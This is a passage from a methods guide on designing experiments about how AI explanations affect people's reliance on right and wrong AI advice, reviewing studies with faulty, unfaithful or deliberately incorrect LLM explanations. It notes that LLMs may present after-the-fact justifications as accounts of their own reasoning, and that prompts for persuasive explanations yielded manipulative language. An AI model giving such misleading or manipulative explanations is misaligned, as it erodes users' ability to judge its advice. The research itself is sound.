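How often explanations reveal a model's errors depends on how the researchers obtained them. An LLM told to justify a given diagnosis, as in the dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, is unlikely to mention a flaw in it. A heat map might reveal an error more often, but only if the error has a visible cause that the user recognises.

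### Crossing the advice with the explanation

Researchers can separate these effects by combining right and wrong advice with sound and faulty explanations, and including a group that sees no explanation. In the table below, a sound explanation lists features that the mole has and that suggest the recommended diagnosis. A faulty one gets the features wrong in a way users can notice. The figures are invented, and the bottom row repeats the three percentages from the previous example.

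| Advice accepted | No explanation | Sound explanation | Faulty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 80% | 90% | 65% |
| Advice wrong | 60% | 75% | 50% |

People here accept more advice when the explanation is sound, whether or not the advice is right. Neither kind of explanation helps them tell right advice from wrong, since the gap between the two rows is 20 points without an explanation and 15 with either kind. But if right advice always came with sound explanations and wrong advice with faulty ones, people would accept 90% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong. If the pairing were reversed, they would accept 65% of the right advice and 75% of the wrong.

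If a study pairs sound explanations only with right advice and faulty explanations only with wrong advice, researchers can't tell whether people reacted to the advice or the explanation. They can separate the two effects by also testing faulty explanations of right advice and sound explanations of wrong advice. Comparing the results with those of the groups without explanations then shows whether sound explanations helped, faulty ones did damage, or both.

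Researchers have to define "sound" before they predict a result. A factually sound explanation of wrong advice tends to hide the error, because everything in it is true. A faithful explanation of the same advice may expose the error by showing that the model relied on the ruler. Two studies could therefore find opposite effects of "correct" explanations and both be right, because they defined "correct" differently.

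Where possible, each case should have both a sound and a faulty explanation, with participants randomly assigned to see one or the other. Otherwise the faulty explanations may end up on the harder cases. The participants who see no explanations should be a separate group, because a few bad explanations could make someone suspicious of all later advice.

### Birds and chest X-rays

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) gave 136 people right and wrong AI advice, with correct and incorrect explanations. They classed 83 of them as bird experts based on a short quiz. Each participant identified 12 birds, first alone and then with the AI's answer and an explanation. The AI was right on six of the birds. Half the explanations for its right answers were incorrect, as were half of those for its wrong answers.

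Some participants read a description of the bird. Others saw the three photographs from the AI's training data that were most similar to the one they were judging. The researchers called these photographs a correct explanation if all three showed the species the AI had named, even when the AI was wrong. The results below are for the photographs.

| | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|
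| Experts: relative AI reliance | 56% | 40% |
| Experts: relative self-reliance | 29% | 57% |
| Non-experts: relative AI reliance | 91% | 65% |
| Non-experts: relative self-reliance | 4% | 6% |

When the AI was wrong, experts kept their own correct answer only half as often if the three photographs matched the species the AI named as when they did not. Incorrect photographs may have helped experts because, in about 60% of the cases where both the advice and the explanation were incorrect, the photographs showed the same species as the bird participants were looking at. For one Tennessee warbler, for example, the AI named another species but showed three Tennessee warblers. An expert could recognise this contradiction, which a non-expert would probably miss.

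The results for written descriptions were less clear. Whether the descriptions were correct made no significant difference to experts' self-reliance or to non-experts' reliance on correct advice. Wording such as "definitely" instead of "might be" had no significant effect either.

Because everyone saw explanations, the experiment can't show whether the matching photographs led experts to abandon correct answers or the mismatched ones helped experts keep them. The four combinations also used different bird photographs, which may have differed in difficulty.

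Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, included the missing comparison. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images with an AI that suggested one finding per image and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw the suggestion alone for 20 images, with a heat map for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, from 1 to 7.

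Averaged over all the images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions. This average concealed several differences:

- When the AI was wrong, people with written explanations were 6.2 points less accurate than people with heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both.
- When wrong advice came with written text that the radiologists had rated relatively highly, people agreed with the AI 10.1 points more often than they did without an explanation.
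- When right advice came with a poorly rated explanation, people did better with text than with heat maps, by 6.6 points, because they tended to agree with the text anyway.

Kayser and colleagues call an explanation insightful if it is rated highly and the advice is right, or if it is rated poorly and the advice is wrong. They call the other two combinations deceptive. Deceptive heat maps reduced participants' accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. Insightful explanations that combined text and a heat map improved accuracy significantly, but insightful text alone did not. Participants nevertheless liked the text best and judged the heat-map system to be 17% less accurate than the text system, although the two were equally accurate.

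Explanation quality was not randomly assigned, so an image that is hard to read may produce both a poor explanation and more human mistakes. Kayser and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for differences between images, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. The version without explanations had nothing to rate, so they sorted its images by the average rating of the explanations in the other versions.

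### Incorrect explanations from language models

Researchers can easily use an LLM to write both a sound and a faulty explanation of the same answer. In *Don't Be Fooled*, 160 people learned to distinguish Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian architecture. They classified 12 buildings with or without help from GPT-4o, then six more without help. The AI's answers were always right. To get incorrect explanations, the researchers prompted the model to justify its answer with features of another style. They checked that participants could not spot the mistake just by looking at the building.

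| Group | Accuracy in main task | Accuracy afterwards, without AI | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

In the main task, people were significantly less accurate with incorrect explanations than with correct ones, but not significantly less accurate than with advice alone. A study without an advice-only group might therefore have exaggerated the damage. The clearest harm was to understanding, as people who had read incorrect explanations described the styles significantly worse than those who had seen only the advice.

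Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues call this a misinformation effect and argue that it also impairs people's ability to do the task alone. The evidence for this impairment is weaker, because accuracy afterwards was not significantly lower with incorrect explanations than with correct ones or with advice alone. The experiment also can't measure overreliance, because the advice was never wrong.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did include wrong answers. They recruited 125 high school graduates, in five groups of 25, who knew some science but would struggle to solve the problems, which came from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, an LLM that writes out a long reasoning trace before it answers. The last column below is calculated from the paper's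 accuracy figures.

| Shown with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so an increase of two or five points over the answer-only group could easily be due to chance. People who read the full traces judged the AI's answers correctly 60.4% of the time, the same as those who read both sides. Two-sided arguments still look promising where accepting a wrong answer is worse than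 rejecting a right one, because the group that read them accepted the fewest wrong answers.

The experiment did not vary whether the explanations were faithful. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered, so they concern the answer and don't show how R1 reached it. To test the effect of faithfulness, researchers would need two equally plausible explanations of the same answer, of the same length, only one of which describes what the model used to reach it.

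### Reasons that users don't expect or can't follow

A user may reject advice because the reason given for it seems improper, even if the advice is right. Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl studied this in 2024 with an AI that predicted from short biographies whether someone was a teacher or a professor. The explanation highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research" or "schools", for some participants and gendered words, such as "he" or "she", for others. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas, that people overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when it highlighted gendered words, because they suspected bias. But these overrides were no more accurate.

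The participants had good reason to object to the process, but they couldn't tell from the highlighted words which answers were wrong. A model that uses "she" as a clue may still be right about a particular teacher. If people respond by rejecting more of both the right and the wrong advice, overreliance falls but their judgement doesn't improve. De-Arteaga adds that the explanations did not lead to fairer decisions either.

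Users may also overlook a mismatch that researchers consider obvious. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), asked 218 people to rate six job applicants from their CVs. An AI gave accurate suitability scores for three applicants and scores that were 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as grades and English skills, had affected the score. The charts for the inaccurate scores were meant to reveal the error. One chart showed an applicant's final grade strongly lowering his score, although the grade on his CV was above average.

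The charts had the opposite effect. People who saw them kept their ratings closer to the inaccurate scores than people who didn't, while the charts made little difference for accurate scores. This result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs another test. Participants also found the inaccurate scores less expected than the accurate ones, but the charts did not strengthen this reaction as Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted. Still, researchers can't assume that an explanation exposes a flaw just because they designed it to.

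If a chart or a medical term is too difficult, people may ignore the explanation or simply accept it as a sign of the AI's competence, and researchers could wrongly conclude that its content was useless. To check for this, researchers can write the same reasons in technical and plain language and assign the versions at random. They can also give a short test beforehand, like the bird quiz, to see whether the effect depends on people's knowledge, and ask a comprehension question in a pilot study to see whether people understood the explanation.

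### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A dermatologist can check whether a mole has an irregular colour pattern, but researchers have to test the model to find out whether it used that pattern. They can digitally remove the pattern from the photo and run the prediction again. If the prediction doesn't change, an explanation based on the pattern is probably unfaithful. They can run the same test on the ruler in the photo. If removing it lowers the predicted probability of melanoma from 80% to 30%, the ruler affected the prediction, and an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete at best.

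The results of such tests can depend on how researchers remove a feature, because an edited patch of skin may itself affect the model. Researchers can instead build artificial cases in which they know which part of the input determines the answer, then measure how much of that part the explanation highlights. Even then, an accurate model might have used some other clue.

Researchers can test a written explanation by checking whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies this test to LLMs' explanations of their own behaviour, with other AI models making the predictions. The explanations improved predictions on average, but not for every combination of model and dataset. Some were "highly misleading", meaning that every predictor got the answer wrong after reading them. Researchers could use such cases as the unfaithful explanations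 in an experiment. They should first run the model several times on each case, because varying answers can make a faithful explanation look unfaithful.

Two explanation methods can also highlight different features for the same prediction, even if both work as designed. Bove and colleagues point out that the methods may rest on different assumptions about what an explanation should capture. Researchers should therefore choose the method and its settings before they see how participants respond.

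A better faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that people learn more. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. The AI's classification depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. A heat map highlighted either exactly that stretch or an area shifted to the side that only partly overlapped it.

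| Overlap with the stretch that mattered | AI's answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% overlap than at 100%, but reducing overlap further to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. Even with perfect heat maps, some people's accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

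This experiment measured understanding, not reliance, because participants predicted the AI's answers instead of deciding whether to follow them. It still suggests that researchers should compare explanations that differ a lot in faithfulness. If two methods differ by only a few points on a technical score, finding no difference between the groups would be weak evidence that faithfulness doesn't matter.

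### Expert ratings and signs that people noticed

Experts should rate the explanations before the analysis, without knowing how participants responded to them. Ideally, they also wouldn't know whether the advice was right, but this is difficult when they can diagnose the case themselves. In the X-ray study, the same three radiologists judged both the advice and the explanations, and someone who has just marked a diagnosis as wrong may mark down its explanation too. One group of experts could judge the advice while another answers narrower questions about the explanation, such as "Is this feature visible in the image?" and "Does it normally suggest this diagnosis?"

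At least two people should rate each explanation independently, and the researchers should report how often the raters agreed. Morrison and colleagues excluded explanations when raters could not resolve a disagreement. This gives a cleaner comparison, but it removes the ambiguous explanations that users may find hardest to judge.

Users' ratings of explanations cannot replace measures of their performance. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) gave 136 people answers to questions about a text, half of them wrong, with explanations made by people or machines. Participants found words highlighted by people more helpful than words highlighted by machines, but their performance did not differ significantly between the types of explanation. Those who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations tended to perform worse. People can rate a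 convincing explanation of a wrong answer highly because it keeps them from noticing the error.

Researchers also need to know whether participants noticed the mismatch. Morrison and colleagues made people click a button to reveal each explanation, and Hunsicker and colleagues later asked participants whether they had seen charts like the one in a screenshot. These checks show that people had the explanation in front of them, but not that they compared it with the case. A more direct check is to ask participants which feature the explanation listed and whether it contradicted anything in the photograph or CV. This should come after the final decision, and preferably only at the end of the study, because the question may make people look for contradictions. Some people in the experiment with curves predicted the AI well but described the wrong rule, so people's answers don't fully reveal what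 influenced them.

Excluding participants who missed the mismatch would bias the result. Suppose people accept 60% of the AI's wrong advice without explanations. With explanations, 40% of people notice the mismatch and accept 30% of the wrong advice, while the rest accept 75%, so the overall rate is 57%. If researchers keep only those who noticed, the explanation appears to halve overreliance. But careful people are more likely to notice a mismatch, and many of them would have caught the AI's error anyway. Researchers should therefore include everyone in the main analysis and report noticing separately.

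### Hand-made or naturally occurring explanations?

With hand-made explanations, researchers can write a sound and a faulty version for each case, match their length and tone, and assign them at random. But the faults may be easier or harder to notice than those that real systems produce. Explanations that people write or draw for an AI may also have little to do with how it works. Pafla and colleagues found little overlap between the words that people highlighted and those that machine methods highlighted for the same answers.

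Asking an LLM for different versions of an explanation can change more than intended. When Marusich and colleagues asked for more persuasive explanations, the most extreme versions also contained exaggerated and manipulative language. Some of the LLM's predictions also changed, so to keep the advice constant, they used only cases where the prediction was the same under every prompt.

Naturally occurring explanations have realistic faults, but their quality usually depends on the case. Kayser and colleagues found that explanations of wrong advice generally contained much less correct information than explanations of correct advice. A random sample may therefore include very few sound explanations of wrong advice, and researchers who add more will change the average effect.

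As a good compromise, researchers can have the real system produce several explanations for each case, ask experts to pick out a sound one and a faulty one, and assign these at random. The researchers can then weight the results by how often each kind occurs in practice. In the invented example, an even mix of sound and faulty explanations would lead people to accept 77.5% of right advice and 62.5% of wrong advice, both slightly worse than with no explanation. But if the real system gave sound explanations for 90% of its right advice and only 20% of its wrong advice, people would accept 87.5% of the right advice and 55% of the wrong advice, both better than with no explanation. To weight the results this way, researchers need a separate random sample of the system's ordinary output, rated in the same way as the explanations in the experiment.

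## How can an experiment separate what is recommended from why it was recommended?

An explanation can change a decision by making the recommendation clearer. Suppose a photograph shows two moles and the AI's output is "melanoma". A dermatologist examines the smaller mole, finds nothing suspicious and rejects the diagnosis. When the output also includes the explanation "The larger mole has black dots at its edge", she looks at that mole and accepts the diagnosis. Researchers who compare the two versions would attribute the change to the AI's reasons, although adding only "in the larger mole" to the diagnosis might have been enough.

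### Clarification, process and justification

The text that accompanies an AI's answer can clarify the answer, describe how the system produced it, or argue that it is right. Many explanations do all three.

| Content | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | | "Melanoma" |
| Clarification | What exactly is the system recommending? | "Melanoma in the larger mole. Probability 80%. Remove the whole mole and have it tested." |
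| Process | What made the system give this answer? | "The ruler and the black dots at the mole's edge raised the score most." |
| Justification | Why might the answer be right? | "The mole has black dots at its edge, which are more common in melanomas than in harmless moles." |

A clarification covers the recommended action, its scope and the system's confidence. Confidence is a borderline case because a high figure also gives the user a reason to accept the recommendation. It is treated as clarification here, but researchers should decide how to classify it before the study begins.

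An explanation that mentions black dots can describe how the model reached its diagnosis or justify the diagnosis. The justification can help the dermatologist with this diagnosis even if the model ignored the dots, because she can check it against the mole. An accurate description of the process can also help her with the next photograph by showing her that the model reacts to rulers.

When an LLM writes the reasons for a recommendation, readers can easily mistake a justification for a description of how the system reached it. An LLM asked why it diagnosed melanoma may answer that it "noticed" black dots at the edge, but it could write the same sentence about a diagnosis it had reached another way. In the dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, the reasons could only be justifications, because an image model made the diagnosis and an LLM argued for it afterwards. Researchers should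 therefore call written reasons a justification unless they have tested whether the reasons are faithful to the process that produced the recommendation.

Researchers can also test whether presentation matters by randomly assigning people to read the same text under one of two headings, "How the system reached this diagnosis" or "Reasons that support this diagnosis". Any difference in reliance beyond chance must then come from what people think they are reading. If the first heading is false, the researchers have to tell participants afterwards.

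### Four groups and three effects

To separate clarification from reasons, researchers can vary both in a 2×2 design. "Reasons" here can mean process or justification, as long as the researchers choose one and say which. All four groups see the same bare answer:

| | No reasons | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| No clarification | N | R |
| Clarification | C | B |

If each letter stands for a group's result, such as the share of wrong advice it accepts, there are three effects to calculate:

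Main effect of clarification = ½ × [(C − N) + (B − R)]

Main effect of reasons = ½ × [(R − N) + (B − C)]

Interaction = (B − C) − (R − N)

The main effect of reasons is the average of their effect on people who see a bare answer and their effect on people who see a clarified one. The interaction is the difference between those two effects. It shows whether reasons have a larger or smaller effect once people know exactly what the system recommends.

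The results below are invented.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer (N) | 70% | 60% |
| With clarification (C) | 80% | 50% |
| With reasons (R) | 80% | 70% |
| With both (B) | 82% | 54% |

For wrong advice, the main effect of clarification is ½ × (−10 − 16) = −13 points, the main effect of reasons is ½ × (10 + 4) = +7 points, and the interaction is 4 − 10 = −6 points.

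A study that compared only the bare answer with the full package would hide the separate effect of the reasons. The package raises acceptance of right advice by 12 points and lowers acceptance of wrong advice by 6, as an explanation should. But clarification alone does almost as well on right advice and better on wrong advice. Adding reasons to a clarified answer raises acceptance of right advice by only 2 points and acceptance of wrong advice by 4. A hospital that saw only the package result might add reasons that do more harm than good.

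The two-group study measures only B − N, the effect of the whole package, which is always the sum of the two main effects. Here that sum is −13 + 7 = −6. But −6 could also come from reasons that reduce overreliance by 6 points and a clarification that has no effect, or from many other combinations. Adding participants would make the estimate of −6 more precise, but it wouldn't show how to divide it between the two.

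The interaction is also useful because reasons nearly always clarify something about the answer. A sentence about black dots tells the dermatologist which mole to look at, even if nobody intended it to. In the example, reasons raise acceptance of right advice by 10 points when the answer is bare and by 2 when it is clear. Some of those 10 points may come from readers who understood the answer only after seeing the reasons. Comparing C with B is therefore a better measure of what the reasons themselves add, because both groups already know which mole the AI means.

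Keeping reasons out of the clarification is easier. "Melanoma in the larger mole" only identifies the mole, but "melanoma in the mole with the suspicious edge" also gives a reason for the diagnosis. In a pilot study, people who don't know the purpose of the experiment can sort the sentences into statements of what the system recommends and statements of why. The researchers can then rewrite any sentence that ends up in both groups. If a clarification that combines action, scope and confidence changes people's decisions, only a further experiment can show which part was responsible.

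To separate process from justification as well, researchers can show participants no reasons, a process text, or a justification, each with and without clarification, which makes six groups. The process text and the justification should be equally long and should both mention features that people can understand. Otherwise, a difference in their effects may come from how they are written.

### Why every group needs the answer

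Adding a group that sees reasons but no recommendation can show whether relevant information helps people by itself. However, researchers can't measure this group's reliance in the usual way, because it has no recommendation to follow.

Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty in *User Reliance on AI Support for Collaborative Partner Selection*. They asked 397 people to design an ideal partner for two joint tasks by dividing 100 points among four traits, including competence and trustworthiness. Participants could revise their points after seeing one of three kinds of AI support. One group saw the AI's allocation, another saw the allocation with an explanation, and the third saw only information about which traits matter for the task.

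For the groups with a recommendation, the researchers measured reliance by how closely people's final points matched the AI's. The group without one had no points to match, so the researchers checked whether people's final ranking agreed with the hints on at least three traits, and nobody in this group could be scored as "full reliance". A difference in reliance between this group and the others could therefore come from the scoring rule. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two groups that received a recommendation, one with an explanation and one without. The quality of the final decision would have been a fairer outcome for all three groups, because researchers can score it the same way whether or not people received a recommendation.

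### Earlier experiments on "what" and "why"

Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), in *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems*, studied software that acts on information about its surroundings. A "why" explanation tells users why the system did something, and a "why not" explanation tells them why it didn't do something else. People understood the system better with "why" explanations than with "why not" explanations. Both types explain the system's behaviour, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of stating more clearly what the system is doing. The result also concerns understanding, which is a different outcome from relying on the system well.

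Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, came closer to the 2×2 design. They put 64 students in a driving simulator with a car that braked by itself when something appeared on the road. One group heard no message. The other three heard "Car is braking", "Obstacle ahead" or "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead". In all four groups the car braked and made a braking sound, so the action was always present, like the bare answer in the design above.

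Koo and colleagues call the message about braking "how" information, but it describes what the car is doing. Their "why" message is a justification, because it gives a fact about the road that the driver can check by looking ahead. Neither message explains how the car's software detected the obstacle or decided to brake.

The researchers measured six aspects of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs. Only the number of times a driver strayed over the edge of the road gave a significant result. Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" strayed 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for drivers who heard both messages. The obstacle warning made no difference without the braking message. A study that had tested "Obstacle ahead" only by itself would have missed this interaction. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only about the car's action made drivers feel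 that the car was in charge, so they became passive.

The evidence for this is weak. Testing three possible effects on each of six measures makes 18 tests. If the tests were independent and the messages did nothing, about 18% of such studies would produce at least one result this strong. The paper also reports that drivers felt worst when they heard both messages, but its printed average scores point in the opposite direction. Since the car braked whatever the driver thought, the experiment can't show whether either message helps people reject a wrong recommendation.

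A model of "agent transparency" from the US Army Research Laboratory makes a similar distinction for people who supervise robots and other automated systems. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) presented it in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. A later paper on the model, *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, describes its three levels:

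- Level 1: the system's current actions and plans
- Level 2: its reasoning process
- Level 3: the outcomes it expects

Level 1 corresponds to the answer and its clarification, and level 2 to the process. Level 3 is harder to place because it can include both clarifications of what following the advice involves ("Removing the mole will leave a small scar") and justifications ("Removing it now will probably prevent the cancer from spreading"). The model has no separate level for evidence that the answer is right.

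The levels are a useful checklist for designing a screen, but turning them directly into experimental groups can mislead researchers. If one group sees level 1, another sees levels 1 and 2, and a third sees all three, the study shows only what each level adds to the ones before it. To learn how expected outcomes (level 3) affect people who haven't read the system's reasoning (level 2), researchers would also need a group that sees only levels 1 and 3.

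### Separate verdicts and explanations for used cars

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) reports a 2×2 experiment with 240 participants who had experience of buying or judging used cars. Each participant saw 16 real listings from a German website, with photographs and technical details, and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. An LLM gave a verdict on each car and was right on 75% of them, judged against the opinion of three car experts.

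All four groups of 60 saw the LLM's overall verdict. Two groups also saw separate verdicts based only on the photographs and only on the technical details. One of these two groups, and one of the other two, received written explanations. The first two columns below are calculated from the paper's figures.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
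| With separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

The formulas give a main effect of about 3 points for explanations, ½ × (2.1 + 3.8), and about 2 points for separate verdicts, ½ × (1.3 + 3.0). The interaction is 1.7 points. A study with only the first and last groups would have found a gain of 5.1 points but could not have separated these effects.

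In the paper's statistical model, the odds of a correct decision were 1.16 times as high with explanations. The researchers' planned one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, was significant (p = 0.025). The two-sided 95% confidence interval runs from 1.00 to 1.33, so the evidence for a benefit is borderline. Neither the effect of separate verdicts nor the interaction was significant. With 60 people per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 3.7 points, so it could easily have missed effects of the size observed.

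People who saw explanations followed right advice more often than people who didn't (74.6% of the time compared with 69.9%), and they did not override wrong advice significantly less often (37.7% compared with 40.0%). Showing separate verdicts had a similar effect on how often people followed right advice, but it also made them less likely to override wrong advice (35.8% compared with 41.9%, p = 0.040). In all four groups, people followed right advice only 8 to 13 percentage points more often than wrong advice, and the group with the most information distinguished the two barely better than the group with the least. Accuracy rose mainly because people followed the AI more often and its advice was usually right.

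Showing the two separate verdicts cut the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25.0% when the verdicts agreed, but changed almost nothing when they conflicted. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate in both situations, so agreement was no sign that the overall verdict was right, but people apparently treated it as one. Extra information about what a system concluded can therefore work as a reason to believe it.

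These separate verdicts look more like a description of the process than a clarification in the sense used above, because they don't specify how much too high the price is or how sure the system is. They suggest that the LLM judged the photographs and the details separately and then combined the results. But the overall verdict came from its own query, which contained the photographs and details but not the two separate verdicts. An experiment on clarification would have to add something like "at least 10% above the usual price for this model", and show the same wording to people with and without explanations.

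The fourth group also has a flaw. People who saw only the overall verdict received one explanation, while people who saw all three verdicts received three. The explanations appeared to help people with separate verdicts more, but even if this difference were reliable, it could come from the amount of text. A cleaner design would show both groups the same single explanation of the overall verdict.

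### Explanations when people can read the evidence

A justification often summarises evidence that users could read for themselves. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied how people use justifications and evidence together. In their experiment, 208 people checked eight factual claims with help from an LLM. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it. Participants saw the LLM's verdict ("false"), a certainty figure and two boxes they could click to read the documents behind the verdict. They then chose between using the verdict and doing more research. The LLM's verdicts were right for half of the claims.

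One group received reasons for the verdict. For the windmill claim, these included a quotation from one of the documents, which stated that a windmill at a good site could pay back the energy in three years or less. Another group received reasons for the certainty figure, which described the passages that had raised or lowered the LLM's certainty. The control group read only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the figure.

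The reasons for the verdict are a good example of a justification presented as an account of how the LLM decided. The researchers obtained them by asking the LLM to explain its verdict using the documents. Each text began by introducing "the parts of the evidence with the most impact" on the verdict, although nothing in this method measured impact. The reasons for the certainty figure more plausibly described the LLM's process, because a separate step first identified passages that influenced its certainty. However, the LLM then put the result into words, and the researchers edited some of the texts.

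| | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty repeated | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. But the seven-point gap between the two kinds of reasons is large enough to matter if it is real, and each group had only about 70 people, each judging four wrong verdicts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the two kinds of reasons are equally safe.

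The clearest effect of the reasons was that people who received them were much less likely to open all the documents. Some people apparently used the reasons as a summary. This saves time when the summary is accurate, but it also means fewer people see the passages that a poor summary leaves out.

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people judge the AI's output and suggest that it may explain why the explanations did not increase overreliance. This is plausible. Participants reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and some said that they had noticed contradictions between the explanation and the documents. But everyone could open the evidence, so there was no group to show what would have happened without it. People who opened more documents may also have been more careful to begin with. To measure the effect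 of access, researchers could randomly assign both the evidence and the reasons:

| | No reasons | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| No access to evidence | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
| Access to evidence | Verdict and evidence | Verdict, evidence and reasons |

If evidence protects people from persuasive reasons, then reasons should make people use wrong verdicts more often in the top row but not in the bottom row. The formula above measures this interaction.

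The question people were asked also affected what the study could measure. In early trials, Warren and colleagues asked whether each claim was true or false, and people read the documents so closely that they paid little attention to the AI. The researchers then asked people to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, with a limit of five minutes per claim. These changes made people consider the AI's output, but someone who chose more research when the verdict was wrong may not have noticed the mistake.

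The same experiment appears as a chapter in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so the two works are not independent evidence.

### Revealing the answer first and the reasons later

Another way to separate the answer from the reasons is to show them one after the other and ask for a decision after each. Cohen and colleagues did this in the visual-puzzle part of their April 2026 study. The 27 participants chose the missing panel of a pattern, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own, and finally saw an explanation and could revise again. The explanation was text written by an LLM in one half of the experiment and a heat map from a different model in the other.

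| | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI output | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Accuracy rose after people saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same after they read the explanation. Confidence didn't rise until they saw the explanation (p = 0.010). The explanations did not help people find errors. When the AI was wrong, people were right 33.7% of the time both before and after they read the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

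A staged reveal is efficient because it compares each person's decisions on the same puzzle with the same AI answer. But the explanation is not the only thing that changes between the second and third decisions.

People who get an explanation also look at the puzzle for longer and have to answer again, and either could make them more confident. No group in the study took a third look without an explanation, so we can't tell how much of the 0.20-point rise in confidence came from the explanations. The accuracy result has the same problem. If a third look improves accuracy and the explanations reduce it, the two effects could cancel out.

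The solution is a group that goes through all three stages but sees no reasons at the last one. If Y₂ and Y₃ are the results after the second and third stages, the effect of the reasons is:

(Y₃ − Y₂ with reasons) − (Y₃ − Y₂ without reasons)

For example, if confidence rose by 0.20 points in the group that saw a recommendation with reasons and by 0.15 points in the group that saw it without them, the reasons would account for only 0.05 points of the increase. The group without reasons could see a neutral text of the same length instead.

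In a staged reveal, people have already responded to the AI's answer when the explanation appears, and they may not want to change their minds again. The experiment therefore measures what the explanation adds once people have considered the answer, which may be less than it adds when both appear together, as they do on most real screens. An additional group doesn't solve this problem, and researchers can rarely reverse the order because an explanation usually gives the answer away. For example, someone who reads that the black dots are typical of melanoma knows what the diagnosis will be.

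Explanations of earlier puzzles can also affect how people treat the next answer shown without an explanation. In the study, people who started with the LLM's texts were right 43.1% of the time early in the task, compared with 20.0% of those who started with heat maps. Cohen and colleagues don't draw strong conclusions from this difference because the groups were small. But it shows why researchers should vary the order of explanation types and report the results for each order. They can also compare only each person's first puzzle, although this leaves very little data.

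Researchers can check the result of a staged reveal by repeating the experiment with separate groups who see everything at once. Cohen and colleagues did this with similar puzzles and five groups of 20 students. People without AI were right 24.6% of the time. The four groups with AI were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time, and adding an LLM's text, a heat map or the probabilities of the possible answers made no significant difference. As in the staged reveal, the AI's answer accounted for most of the improvement.

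People with written explanations saw the LLM's answers, people with heat maps or probabilities saw the other model's, and people with bare answers saw a mixture. The groups therefore differed in the AI's recommendations as well as its explanations. The advice was equally accurate in every group, but people may find one model's mistakes more convincing than the other's. Showing every group the same model's answers to the same puzzles would have avoided this problem.

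## How many people, cases and AI errors does a study need, and how should it be analysed?

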